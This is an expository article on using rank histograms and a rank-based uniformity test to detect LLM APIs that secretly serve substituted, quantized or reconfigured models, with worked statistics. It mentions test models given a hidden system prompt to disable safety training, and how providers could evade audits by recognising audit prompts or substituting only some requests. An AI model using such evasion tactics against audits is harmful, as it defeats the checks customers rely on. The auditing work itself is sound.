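# Rank Histograms as a Test of Whether an API Serves the Claimed Language Model

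## What a rank histogram is and why it suits an API audit

A rank histogram is a bar chart that weather forecasters use to check ensemble forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same occasion, meant as draws from one probability distribution. For each occasion, the forecaster sorts the ensemble from lowest to highest and adds one to the count for the position where the observed value falls. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, the observed value is equally likely to fall in any position, so over many occasions the bars reach roughly the same height. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to test whether a company that sells access to a language model runs the model it advertises.

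### Building one by hand

A single weather forecast doesn't show how wrong it might be. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow over a few days, and the computer model is imperfect too. Weather services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, sometimes varying the model as well, and treat the results, called an ensemble, as a sample of what could happen. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction have done this routinely since 1992.

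A single forecast is easy to score because you can subtract it from the observed value. An ensemble is harder to score because it describes a whole distribution, and there is only one observed value per day. Ideally, the true value would come from the forecast distribution on every occasion. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) point out in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that nobody can test this directly, since one value does not reveal the distribution behind it. Forecasters therefore have to pool many occasions, and ranks put cold and warm days on the same scale.

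Take an invented five-member forecast of the afternoon temperature in one town, in degrees Celsius:

| Day | Members, sorted | Observed | Members below | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11.2, 12.0, 13.1, 14.4, 15.9 | 12.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 9.8, 10.3, 11.5, 11.9, 12.7 | 13.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 13.0, 14.1, 14.8, 16.2, 17.5 | 14.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Thursday | 15.3, 16.6, 17.0, 18.2, 19.4 | 14.9 | 0 | 1 |
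| Friday | 12.1, 12.9, 14.0, 15.2, 16.8 | 15.7 | 4 | 5 |

The rank is one plus the number of members below the observation, so five members give six possible ranks. The counts for ranks 1 to 6 are 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, which are too few to interpret because five days cannot fill six bins evenly. After 600 independent days, a correct ensemble should put about 100 observations in each bin, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a bin holding 150 would need an explanation. Forecasters usually collect more than one count a day. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course for forecasters, describes a routine in which every grid cell of the forecast map adds a count at every run over several weeks.

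Judging flatness by eye is unreliable when the sample is small, so a formal test is needed. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked statisticians to label more than 400 histograms as uniform or not, and used their answers to estimate how much unevenness a viewer will tolerate. With 100 observations and more than 9 bins, a viewer with that tolerance would wrongly reject a calibrated ensemble more than 33% of the time.

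### Why every rank is equally likely

Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, give a short, general proof that each rank is equally likely. The proof assumes that the observation and the m ensemble members have no ties and are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the m + 1 values does not change their joint distribution. The observation therefore behaves like one more member, and someone given the values without labels could do no better than guess which one was the observation.

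1. Without ties, the m + 1 values fall into exactly one order from lowest to highest, and there are (m + 1)! possible orders.
2. Exchangeability makes all of these orders equally likely, because relabelling the values turns any order into any other without changing its probability. Each order therefore has probability 1/(m + 1)!.
3. Now fix the observation at position k. The m members can fill the remaining positions in m! ways.
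4. The probability of rank k is therefore m!/(m + 1)! = 1/(m + 1), whatever k is.

Five members and the observation can be ordered in 720 ways. The observation comes third in 120 of them, so the chance of rank 3 is 120/720, or one in six.

This result needs few assumptions. The temperature can follow a distribution of any shape. The distribution can also change from day to day, because the chance of each rank is 1/(m + 1) on each day and therefore over all the days together. The values don't have to be independent either. If someone draws numbered balls from an urn without putting them back, each draw changes what is left, but every order of the balls is equally likely. Bröcker and Kantz prefer exchangeability to independence as the basic assumption because members that are independent given the forecasting system's state on one day generally stop being independent when a forecaster pools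 different days, but they stay exchangeable.

Exchangeable values give evenly distributed ranks, but a flat histogram does not prove that the values are exchangeable. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that an unreliable ensemble can also produce one.

### Slopes, U shapes and domes

When the bars are uneven, forecasters read the shape as a hint about the fault. A slope points to bias. If the members are too cold, the observation lands above most of them and the bars rise to the right, and if they are too warm, the bars rise to the left. A U shape usually means too little spread. *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, by Marzban, Wang and colleagues, explains that this shape arises when the observation generally falls outside the range of the forecasts. Too much spread gives a dome, because the observation often lands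 near the middle of the members.

If five ensemble members are centred correctly but almost coincide, the observation falls below all of them half the time and above all of them the other half, so the four middle bins stay empty. If the members instead scatter far more widely than the weather itself, whether each one lies above or below the observation is close to a coin toss, and ranks 1 to 6 receive shares of about 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. A correct ensemble would give each rank one sixth, a little over 5/32.

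According to Heinrich, three groups independently proposed the method in the 1990s. Anderson's *A method for producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* (1996) used the ensemble members to divide the number line into bins, each equally likely to contain the truth. Hamill and Colucci's *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts* (1997) examined a prototype 15-member ensemble on 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996. Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss contributed *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems* (1997) to a workshop at the European Centre, and many forecasters still call the chart a Talagrand diagram. It remains a standard tool, though Dirkson and Buehner complain that forecasting centres rely too heavily on it and on a related comparison of spread with error.

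### The audit problem

Companies sell access to language models through an API, which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive text back. The customer can't see which model produced the text, and Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why it might not be the advertised one. A provider might substitute a smaller or compressed version because large models are expensive to serve and slow to begin answering. It might also run a version with altered behaviour, on purpose or through an unnoticed configuration mistake.

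A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting T controls how varied the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperatures near zero, the software draws the more likely token almost every time.

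Quantization means storing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each. Nine billion weights take up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights shifts the token probabilities, though often only slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it can change a model's behaviour a little or a great deal.

The audit concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor runs an authentic copy, the reference model, on local hardware and can draw as many responses from it as wanted. The target is the model answering behind the API, and the auditor sees only its text. Each API call costs money and returns one response. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, distinguish a provider that replaces the claimed model on every request from one that replaces it on only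 a fraction of requests. That fraction is the substitution rate, q. At q = 0.1, nine in ten responses still come from the claimed model.

The audit tests a null hypothesis, a default explanation that the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that, for every prompt and under the same settings, the target and the reference model produce each possible response with the same probability. From the responses, the auditor computes a number that measures how far the evidence departs from this hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. To limit the risk of accusing an honest provider, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value falls below the significance level, a cut-off fixed beforehand. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.05, which allows about one false alarm in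 every twenty audits of honest providers.

Suppose an auditor sends ten prompts, draws five reference responses for each, and decides in advance to count how often the API response ranks highest. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability one sixth on each prompt. Four top ranks give a p-value of 0.07 and five give 0.015, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis with five but not with four. The rank-based uniformity test uses all the ranks, but its p-value has the same meaning.

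### How common false model claims are

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied shadow APIs, third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the responses come from. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three of the services on eight models each, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and matches the responses against a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the responses matched a model other than the one claimed. At 3 more they matched the claimed model, but at an unusually large distance from the official version. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

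The tool's errors are unlikely to explain much of this. In a controlled trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints that served the claimed model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average. The larger doubt is whether the results generalize, because the researchers picked the three services for popularity, accessibility and coverage of models. They decline to extend the figures to the other 14 services, let alone to the whole API market. Most of the endpoints also claimed to serve proprietary models, which the rank method could not have tested because outside auditors don't have the weights. Six endpoints claimed to serve DeepSeek models, which are open, and four of them failed.

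The same study gives a reason to compare whole distributions of responses instead of benchmark scores. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, a gap that a customer would hardly notice. The two models differed clearly only on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%. The fingerprints of Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 83.82% through the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think it plausible that the services ran the authentic model with its reasoning switched off or reduced. An audit's null hypothesis covers that case too, because it concerns how the target model behaves under given settings as well as which model it is.

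### From the weather to the API

Rank histograms suit an API audit because a model's responses to one prompt already form an ensemble. The software draws tokens at random, so sending the same prompt to the reference model m times yields m draws from one distribution. The API response serves as the observation.

| Weather forecast | API audit |
|---|---|
| Occasion (one day, one place) | Prompt |
| Ensemble of m members | m responses from the reference model |
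| Observed value | One response from the API |
| Temperature in degrees, or another measured quantity | Score of a response |
| What the tester doubts: the ensemble | What the tester doubts: the single response |

To rank text responses, the auditor chooses a score function, which turns a prompt and response into one number, and ranks the API response's score among the m reference scores. If the provider is honest and the settings match, the API response is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the m reference responses. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, so the proof applies and each rank has probability 1/(m + 1), provided the auditor breaks any ties at random. The auditor has a better reason to expect exchangeability than a forecaster, who can only hope that it holds between a computer simulation and the real atmosphere.

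The prompts can differ as much as the auditor likes. Responses to a recipe request and to a question about tax law have very different distributions, but the ranks from both are uniform under the null hypothesis, so the auditor can pool them. An audit with n prompts also needs only n paid queries, because the auditor generates the other n × m responses on their own hardware.

As the last row of the table shows, a forecaster trusts the observation and tests the ensemble, while an auditor trusts the ensemble, having run the model that produced it, and tests where the single response came from. The ranks are calculated the same way, but the histogram's shape is interpreted differently. A U shape would lead a forecaster to suspect that the ensemble is too narrow, and an auditor to suspect that the target's scores vary more than the reference model's. For the auditor, a dome suggests that the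 target's scores vary less, and bars rising to the right suggest that they tend to be higher.

A forecaster gets only one observation per day, but an auditor could buy a second response to the same prompt, so taking one per prompt is a decision about how to spend the budget. The auditor also chooses the prompts, while a forecaster cannot choose the weather. Choosing prompts carries a risk that forecasters don't face, because a dishonest provider that learned to recognise audit prompts could send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues therefore want audit prompts to look like ordinary customer traffic.

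## How the rank-based uniformity test works

Zhu and colleagues described the rank-based uniformity test in June 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The test turns the ranks from n prompts, with m reference responses each, into a single p-value. The null hypothesis covers every possible prompt, so a difference on one prompt makes it false.

In the standard setup, n and m are both 100, the temperature is 0.5 and each response stops after 30 tokens. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. One audit therefore takes 100 paid queries and 10,000 local responses, which Zhu and colleagues generated on a single graphics card.

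### Scoring a response

The test ranks responses by their log-rank score, which measures how unusual the wording of a response is for the reference model. To calculate it, the auditor's software feeds the prompt and the finished response through the reference model. At each place in the response, the software sorts the model's vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token and records the position of the token in the response. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these positions.

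Suppose the five tokens of a short response have positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. Their logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10, 0 and 0.69, and the score is the average, 0.36. A response containing only most-likely tokens scores 0, the lowest possible value. The logarithm keeps one rare token from dominating the score, because a token in position 1,000 adds only 6.9 to the sum.

The original definition of log-rank is slightly ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues define the token rank as an average position and log-rank as its logarithm, which could mean averaging before taking the logarithm. The example response would then score 0.47. Two later reimplementations average the logarithms instead. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *API-TAIL*, where they compare the test with their own audit. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of providers that inflate the number of tokens they bill for, does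 the same.

The API returns text, so the auditor has to split it back into tokens before scoring it. The reference responses should go through the same conversion. Otherwise the conversion could make the API response differ from the reference responses even when the provider is honest, and the m + 1 scores would no longer be exchangeable.

### From scores to a p-value

For each prompt, the auditor counts how many of the m reference scores lie below the API response's score and how many equal it. The rank statistic r puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

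r = (number below + U × number tied) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each prompt. It breaks ties, which occur because a model at low temperature often repeats itself and because different short responses can share a score. If 30 of 100 reference scores lie below the API score and 20 equal it, r is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. An r near 0 means the API response is more typical of the reference model than nearly all of the model's own responses, and an r near 1 means it is less typical.

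Here is an invented audit with four prompts and five reference responses for each:

| Prompt | Reference scores, sorted | API score | Below | Tied | U | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.47, 0.60 | 0.36 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.00, 0.00, 0.14, 0.22, 0.35 | 0.00 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.55, 0.61, 0.74, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.44 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

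The API response to prompt C has nearly twice the score of the response to prompt D but a lower r, because the reference model's responses to C also score high.

The auditor then sorts the n values of r and measures their distance from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)², summed over i = 1 to n

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is the middle of the i-th of n equal slices of the scale from 0 to 1. The i-th smallest value would sit there if the values were spread perfectly evenly. In the example, the four midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the sorted values are 0.28, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. The gaps are 0.155, 0.225, 0.175 and 0.125. Their squares add up to 0.121, and adding 1/48 gives ω² = 0.142.

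An auditor can estimate the p-value by simulating uniform ranks. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* used 200,000 simulated samples. Uniform ranks give an average ω² of 1/6 (0.167), so 0.142 is unremarkable. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when ω² exceeds about 0.44 for four prompts or 0.46 for a hundred. If all four API responses had scored above all their references, ω² would have been 1.33 and the auditor would have rejected it.

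Because the statistic uses the values of r directly, the auditor doesn't have to choose a number of bins and avoids the trouble Heinrich found with judging histograms by eye. But ω² doesn't show the direction of a fault, because replacing every r with 1 − r leaves it unchanged. An auditor who wants to know what kind of difference caused a rejection still has to draw the histogram.

### How log-rank won

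Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank by experiment from five candidates, all calculated from the reference model's probabilities:

- log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole response
- token rank, the average position without the logarithm
- log-rank
- entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over possible next tokens
- the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, which other researchers had devised for detecting machine-written text

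In each of 500 trials, they picked 10 WildChat prompts at random and generated 50 responses per prompt from the reference model and 50 from an altered version. For each prompt and score function, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random response from the altered model scores higher than a random response from the reference model, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means neither model's responses tend to score higher. They averaged the AUROC over the 10 prompts, which gave 500 averages per score function, and looked for the function whose averages lay furthest from 0.5.

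Log-rank performed best across the comparisons, which tested each of three models (Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) against quantized copies, copies with a hidden system prompt meant to disable their safety training, and copies running on other hardware or at commercial providers.

The AUROC for a prompt equals the expected value of r, since both are the probability that a reference score is lower plus half the probability of a tie. The experiment therefore compared the five functions by how far they moved the average rank, which favours a score whose histogram tilts the same way on most prompts. If an altered model produced both more very low and more very high scores, its AUROC could stay at 0.5 even though the histogram was clearly U-shaped. Log-rank's win is good evidence that it detects consistent shifts, but weaker evidence that it is the best choice for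 every kind of difference.

The same three models also appear in the main detection experiments, so another score might do better on a model outside this group. A poor choice of score would not make the test wrongly flag honest providers more often, because under the null hypothesis the ranks are uniform for any score function the auditor fixes in advance. It would only make real differences harder to detect.

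### Why a lower temperature tilts the histogram

When an API serves a language model at a lower temperature than the one used to generate the reference ensemble, its responses pile up at the left end of the rank histogram under the log-rank score. Lowering the temperature makes responses less varied because the model sticks more closely to likely tokens, and the most typical responses have the lowest log-rank scores. Reduced variety would produce a dome in the middle of the histogram for a quantity like air temperature, which can be unusually high or low, with typical values in between.

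We can check this with a model that writes one-token responses from a four-token vocabulary. At the agreed temperature, the token probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The provider secretly halves the temperature, which squares each probability and then rescales them all to sum to 1. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same, so each response keeps its score and only the response frequencies change.

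| Token | Reference probability | Target probability | Range of r | Height of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0 to 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Least likely | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.33 |

With many reference responses, about 40% are the most likely token. An API response with the same token ties with all of those, and U spreads its r evenly between 0 and 0.4. The histogram's height over that range is the token's target probability divided by its reference probability, and a flat histogram would have height 1 throughout. The heights fall steadily from left to right, with no dome. This happens for any set of unequal probabilities, because lowering the temperature multiplies the probabilities of likely tokens by more than those of unlikely ones.

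Longer responses make the tilt steeper. If a response consists of 30 independent tokens with these probabilities, halving the temperature lowers the average score from 0.57 to 0.40. This drop is about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the reference scores, while the standard deviation shrinks by only a tenth. Under a normal approximation, roughly 70% of the API responses would fall in the lowest tenth of the histogram and almost none in the highest tenth. Tokens in real text depend on one another, so the size of the effect will differ.

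Raising the temperature instead tilts the histogram up to the right. A different model can also cause this tilt, because it sometimes writes tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. A slope therefore shows that the scores have shifted, but not whether a setting or the model changed. In a case study, Zhu and colleagues found that their test was more sensitive to altered sampling settings than the two alternatives they tried. They consider this an advantage, because a customer who asks for one temperature should not get another.

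Mei and colleagues consider how the same sensitivity affects honest providers, who often adjust sampling settings without documenting it. They argue that such adjustments mostly shift the whole batch of responses together, while a provider that substitutes another model on some requests adds individual responses that stay unusual at any temperature. In a histogram, this kind of substitution could look more like a spike than a slope. If a substitute answers 10% of requests and its responses always land in the top tenth of ranks, that tenth rises to 1.9 times its expected height under uniformity, and the others drop to 0.9 times. Substitutes that resemble the claimed model more closely would be much less obvious in the histogram.

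### Correcting for a small reference sample

The published formula does not make r exactly uniform, even when the provider is honest. Without ties, the number of reference scores below the API score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) also proves this result and uses it to check statistical software. The formula divides the count of lower reference scores by m, so r can only be 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. Its mean is 1/2, the same as for a uniform variable on [0, 1], but its variance is (m + 2)/(12m) rather than 1/12. That is 2% too large at m = 100 and 20% too large at m = 10.

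The excess variance arises because r estimates the API response's percentile from only m reference responses. The estimate is correct on average, but its noise adds 1/(6m) to the variance. With unlimited reference responses, r would be the exact percentile.

For a test, what matters is how much this inflates ω². Working through the expectation for an honest provider without ties gives an average ω² of

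(m² + 2m + n) / (6m(m + 1))

instead of 1/6. With n = m = 100, the average is 0.170, about 2% too high, which hardly matters. With 100 prompts and only 10 reference responses each, it is 0.333, twice the correct value. The average doubles whenever n equals m², so an audit of 10,000 prompts would have the same problem at m = 100. An auditor who looked up the cut-off for uniform ranks would then accuse honest providers too often.

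One solution is to simulate the null distribution from the m + 1 possible values of r. Changing the formula is simpler:

r = (number below + U × (number tied + 1)) / (m + 1)

This version counts the API response as a member of its own tied group, and it is exactly uniform for every m, with or without ties. The proof extends the ordering argument for rank histograms:

1. Put the API score and the m reference scores into one pool and forget which is which. If they are exchangeable, each of the m + 1 scores is equally likely to be the API's.
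2. Take any group of c equal scores in the pool, with a scores below it. A score with no equals is a group of one. The API score belongs to this group with probability c/(m + 1).
3. If it does, a scores lie below it and c − 1 reference scores tie with it. The formula becomes r = (a + U × c)/(m + 1), which is spread evenly over the stretch from a/(m + 1) to (a + c)/(m + 1).
4. The length of that stretch is c/(m + 1), the same as the probability of landing in it. The stretches for all the groups cover the scale from 0 to 1 without gaps or overlaps, so the height of the distribution is 1 everywhere.

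*Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) proves the equivalent result for conformal testing, which judges a new observation by its rank among earlier ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces the randomized method and its exact guarantee to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2005. Mei and colleagues used the corrected formula with m = 100 when they reimplemented the audit. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* uses the original formula, also with m = 100, where the difference between the two is small.

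In the four-prompt example, the corrected ranks are 0.58, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.90, and ω² falls from 0.142 to 0.121. Prompt D no longer has the extreme value of 1. Five reference responses can show only that a response is probably in the most unusual sixth of what the reference model would write, not that it is more unusual than everything the model would write.

The guarantee depends on drawing U independently of the scores. Deng and Fu show that sorting the random numbers and assigning them in the order of the scores can make the results invalid, even without ties. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) describes another safe way to break ties, which is to add a little random noise to every score before ranking. With either method, two people with the same responses can get different p-values. On prompt B, for example, the corrected r could be anything from 0 to 0.5,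 depending on U. Fixing the random seed before the audit removes the temptation to redraw until the verdict changes.

### From uniform ranks back to equal models

If the models are equal, the ranks are uniform. This is enough to protect an honest provider from false accusation. To clear a provider, the auditor would need the converse, that uniform ranks imply equal models. Zhu and colleagues argue for this converse, assuming that the auditor knows the reference model's exact score distribution for each prompt.

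For a given prompt, each possible score takes up a stretch of the scale from 0 to 1, and the stretch's length is the reference model's probability of producing that score. In the four-token example, the most likely token takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.4. An API response always gets an r within the stretch for its score. If r is uniform, it lands in each stretch with a probability equal to the stretch's length, so the target produces each score exactly as often as the reference model does. A score that the reference model never produces has a stretch of length zero, so if r is uniform, the target never produces it either.

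The two score distributions are therefore the same. If no two responses share a score, the response distributions are also the same. The same argument applies to every prompt, so the models are equal.

The argument requires r to be uniform for each prompt separately and the score function to give every response a different value. The test that Zhu and colleagues run establishes neither condition.

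An auditor who buys one response per prompt gets one value of r for that prompt and can learn almost nothing from it about r's distribution there. The Cramér–von Mises statistic sorts the values from all the prompts together and ignores which prompt each came from. It therefore tests whether the distribution of r, averaged over the prompts, is uniform, and an excess of low values on some prompts can cancel an excess of high values on others.

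Replacing the exact score distribution with m reference responses also weakens the conclusion a little, even for a single prompt. With m = 1, a flat histogram shows only that the API response scores higher than the reference response half the time. If both score distributions were symmetric about the same centre, the target would pass even with three times the spread. In general, without ties, a flat histogram with m reference responses determines the averages of the first m powers of the API response's true percentile. At m = 100, this leaves little room for the score distributions to differ.

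Log-rank can also give different responses the same score, because the average ignores the order of the token positions. If 29 of a response's 30 tokens are the most likely ones and the other is the second most likely, the score is 0.023 wherever that one token occurs, so 30 different responses share it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a unique score for every response is generally infeasible if the auditor also has to calculate the score's distribution. They ask instead for a score that is "sufficiently discriminative", meaning that its distribution differs whenever the models' response distributions differ. That would complete the argument for a single prompt, but log-rank does not always meet this condition, because two models that put the same unlikely tokens in different places can have identical log-rank distributions. Their evidence that log-rank comes close is the AUROC experiment,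 which covers only the altered models they tried.

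## How many queries a verdict needs

An audit that collects only 100 ranks can miss the difference between two models even when the score function separates them well, because the sample is small. With m = 100 there are 101 possible ranks, so a histogram with one bin per rank averages just under one entry per bin. Even an honest provider's histogram will look uneven, with about 37 bins empty, 37 holding one entry and 26 holding two or more. The fullest bin usually holds four or five.

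Wider bins smooth the histogram, but 100 ranks can still be too few to reveal a real tilt. Suppose the target's true histogram rises steadily from two thirds of the flat height at the left edge to four thirds at the right. In five bins, 100 ranks would average 15, 17, 20, 23 and 25. Chance typically moves each count by about 4 in either direction, so it will often hide the slope, and an honest provider's histogram will sometimes slope just as steeply.

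### Tests of flatness

Heinrich calculated how many bins a histogram judged by eye can have while keeping the risk of a mistaken rejection low. With 100 ranks, the risk is about 5% for five bins and about 10% for six. With 50 ranks, it is about 5% for two bins and about 10% for three, but two bins cannot show a U shape or a dome.

The traditional formal test is the chi-square test, which compares the count b in each bin with the count e that a flat histogram would have there:

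X² = Σ (b − e)² / e, summed over the bins

If the ranks are uniform, X² averages one less than the number of bins, and a much larger value is evidence that they are not uniform. The *testing uniformity* page in the manual for Stan, a statistics program, describes the test as simple but "not very highly powered". Power is the probability that a test rejects equality when the models differ.

Real faults tend to push neighbouring bins in the same direction, but the chi-square test makes no use of that pattern because X² ignores the order of the bins. *flatness package, illustrated with weather ensemble forecasts*, a guide to a program for checking rank histograms, demonstrates this with 420 random ranks in 21 bins. The ranks gave an X² of 26.7, which is unremarkable (p = 0.14). Rearranging the same counts from smallest to largest turned the histogram into a staircase but left X² unchanged.

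Elmore made this criticism in *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) and recommended the Cramér–von Mises family of tests, which use cumulative distributions and therefore depend on the order. Elmore preferred two relatives of the statistic that the rank-based uniformity test uses. The Anderson–Darling statistic gives extra weight to gaps near both ends of the scale, and Watson's statistic subtracts the average gap, which makes it more sensitive to errors in spread.

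Jolliffe and Primo kept the chi-square test but split its result into parts, in *Evaluating rank histograms using decompositions of the chi-square test statistic* (2008). The calculation has three steps:

1. For each bin, divide the difference between the actual and expected counts by the square root of the expected count. The squares of these numbers add up to X².
2. Choose a template for a shape, such as a straight slope. The template has one number per bin, and the numbers add up to 0 and their squares to 1.
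3. Multiply the two lists together bin by bin, add the products and square the total. The result is the part of X² that belongs to the chosen shape.

If the histogram is flat, each part exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. R Project's *TestRankhist*, a ready-made version of the test, reports one part for slope and another for convexity (a U or a dome). In the staircase example, the slope part would make up most of the 26.7, so it would be far above 3.84. An auditor who tests several shapes has to raise the cut-off for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

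*Indices of Rank Histogram Flatness and Their Sampling Properties* (Wilks, 2019) compared the chi-square test with two newer measures, one based on absolute differences from the expected counts and one on entropy. Chi-square was generally the most powerful, although the entropy measure did better for small samples from ensembles with too much spread. This is consistent with Elmore, because all three measures ignore the order of the bins.

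How much the choice matters depends on the shape. Heinrich tried out histograms on two, the slope described above and a U that is 0.75 of the flat height in the middle and 1.5 times the flat height at the edges. Large-sample theory gives these approximate chances of detecting each one from 100 ranks at the 5% level:

| Test | Slope | U shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, 101 bins | 8% | 10% |
| Chi-square, 5 bins | 29% | 32% |
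| Cramér–von Mises | 47% | 15% |
| Jolliffe–Primo part for the matching shape | 49% | 61% |

For broad shapes like these, the chi-square test works better with five bins than with 101, because 101 bins allow so many kinds of random unevenness that they obscure the real pattern. Heinrich advises running the test on the original ranks because merging bins loses information, which suits a fault confined to a few ranks.

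The Cramér–von Mises test is nearly optimal for a sloped histogram but does poorly on a U-shaped one. The rank-based uniformity test therefore mainly detects slopes. Log-rank suits it well because Zhu and colleagues chose that score for how far it moves the average rank. To detect a U, an auditor would do better to add a Jolliffe–Primo test for convexity or use Watson's statistic.

### Why small differences are expensive

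Some faults can be detected with very little data. The guide to the flatness program includes a 20-member ensemble for the temperature at Blagnac in France, where the observed value was above every member on 573 of 731 days. If the ensemble were correct, the probability of this happening on two given days would be 1 in 441, so a forecaster could have become suspicious within the first week.

The CvM distance puts a number on the size of a fault:

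D = ∫ (F(x) − x)² dx, from x = 0 to 1

Here F(x) is the share of ranks r at or below x that the auditor would find with unlimited data. For a flat histogram F(x) = x, so D is 0. D is largest, at 1/3, when every r is 0 or every r is 1. It is 1/270 for Heinrich's slope and only 1/840 for the U, which is why the U is so much harder to detect with the Cramér–von Mises test.

When the histogram is close to flat, the average of ω² is about nD + 1/6. The 1/6 comes from chance and doesn't depend on the number of queries, n, while nD grows with every query. The auditor rejects when ω² exceeds about 0.46, so n has to be large enough to raise nD to roughly that level. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small distances and a fixed power, the required n is proportional to 1/D, so halving the distance D doubles the number of queries needed.

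The constant depends on the power the auditor wants. For a tilted histogram, n = 0.46/D gives a slightly better than 50% chance of detection, and n = 0.8/D gives about an 80% chance.

To turn this into a query count, suppose that the reference model's scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution and the target's scores are higher by d standard deviations. A response whose score is z standard deviations above the reference average has r = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a small d, the shift lowers the share of responses at or below that point by about d × φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Squaring this gap and averaging it over the reference model's own scores gives

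D ≈ d² ∫ φ(z)³ dz = d² / (2π√3) ≈ 0.092d²

A shift of half a standard deviation therefore has a distance of about 0.023. The auditor needs 20 queries for slightly better than even odds of detecting it and 35 for 80% power. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, five times smaller, has a distance of 0.00092 and needs about 25 times as many queries, 500 and 870 respectively. The halved temperature in the earlier example moved the average score by 1.8 standard deviations, which a handful of queries would reveal.

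Zhu and colleagues also derive query counts for two idealised attacks on a model whose token frequencies follow a power law. If the attack changes the exponent by a small amount ε, the required n grows as 1/ε², the same pattern as for d. Their result for the second attack, which swaps a random token with the most likely one, is less reliable because their expression for the CvM distance approaches 1 in one of the cases they consider, although the distance can't exceed 1/3.

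### Substituting only some of the requests

A provider can make detection much harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If a fraction q of the ranks comes from the substitute, with cumulative distribution G, and the rest from the genuine model, then

F(x) = (1 − q)x + qG(x)

and the gap F(x) − x equals q(G(x) − x). Every gap shrinks by a factor of q, so the distance shrinks by q² and the required number of queries grows by 1/q². At q = 0.1 the auditor needs 100 times as many queries as for full substitution. The substitute with a shift of half a standard deviation, which 35 queries would probably have exposed, now takes about 3,500.

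The provider's saving is proportional to the fraction q, while the auditor's cost is proportional to 1/q². If the provider cuts q from one half to one tenth, it loses four fifths of its saving but makes the audit 25 times as expensive.

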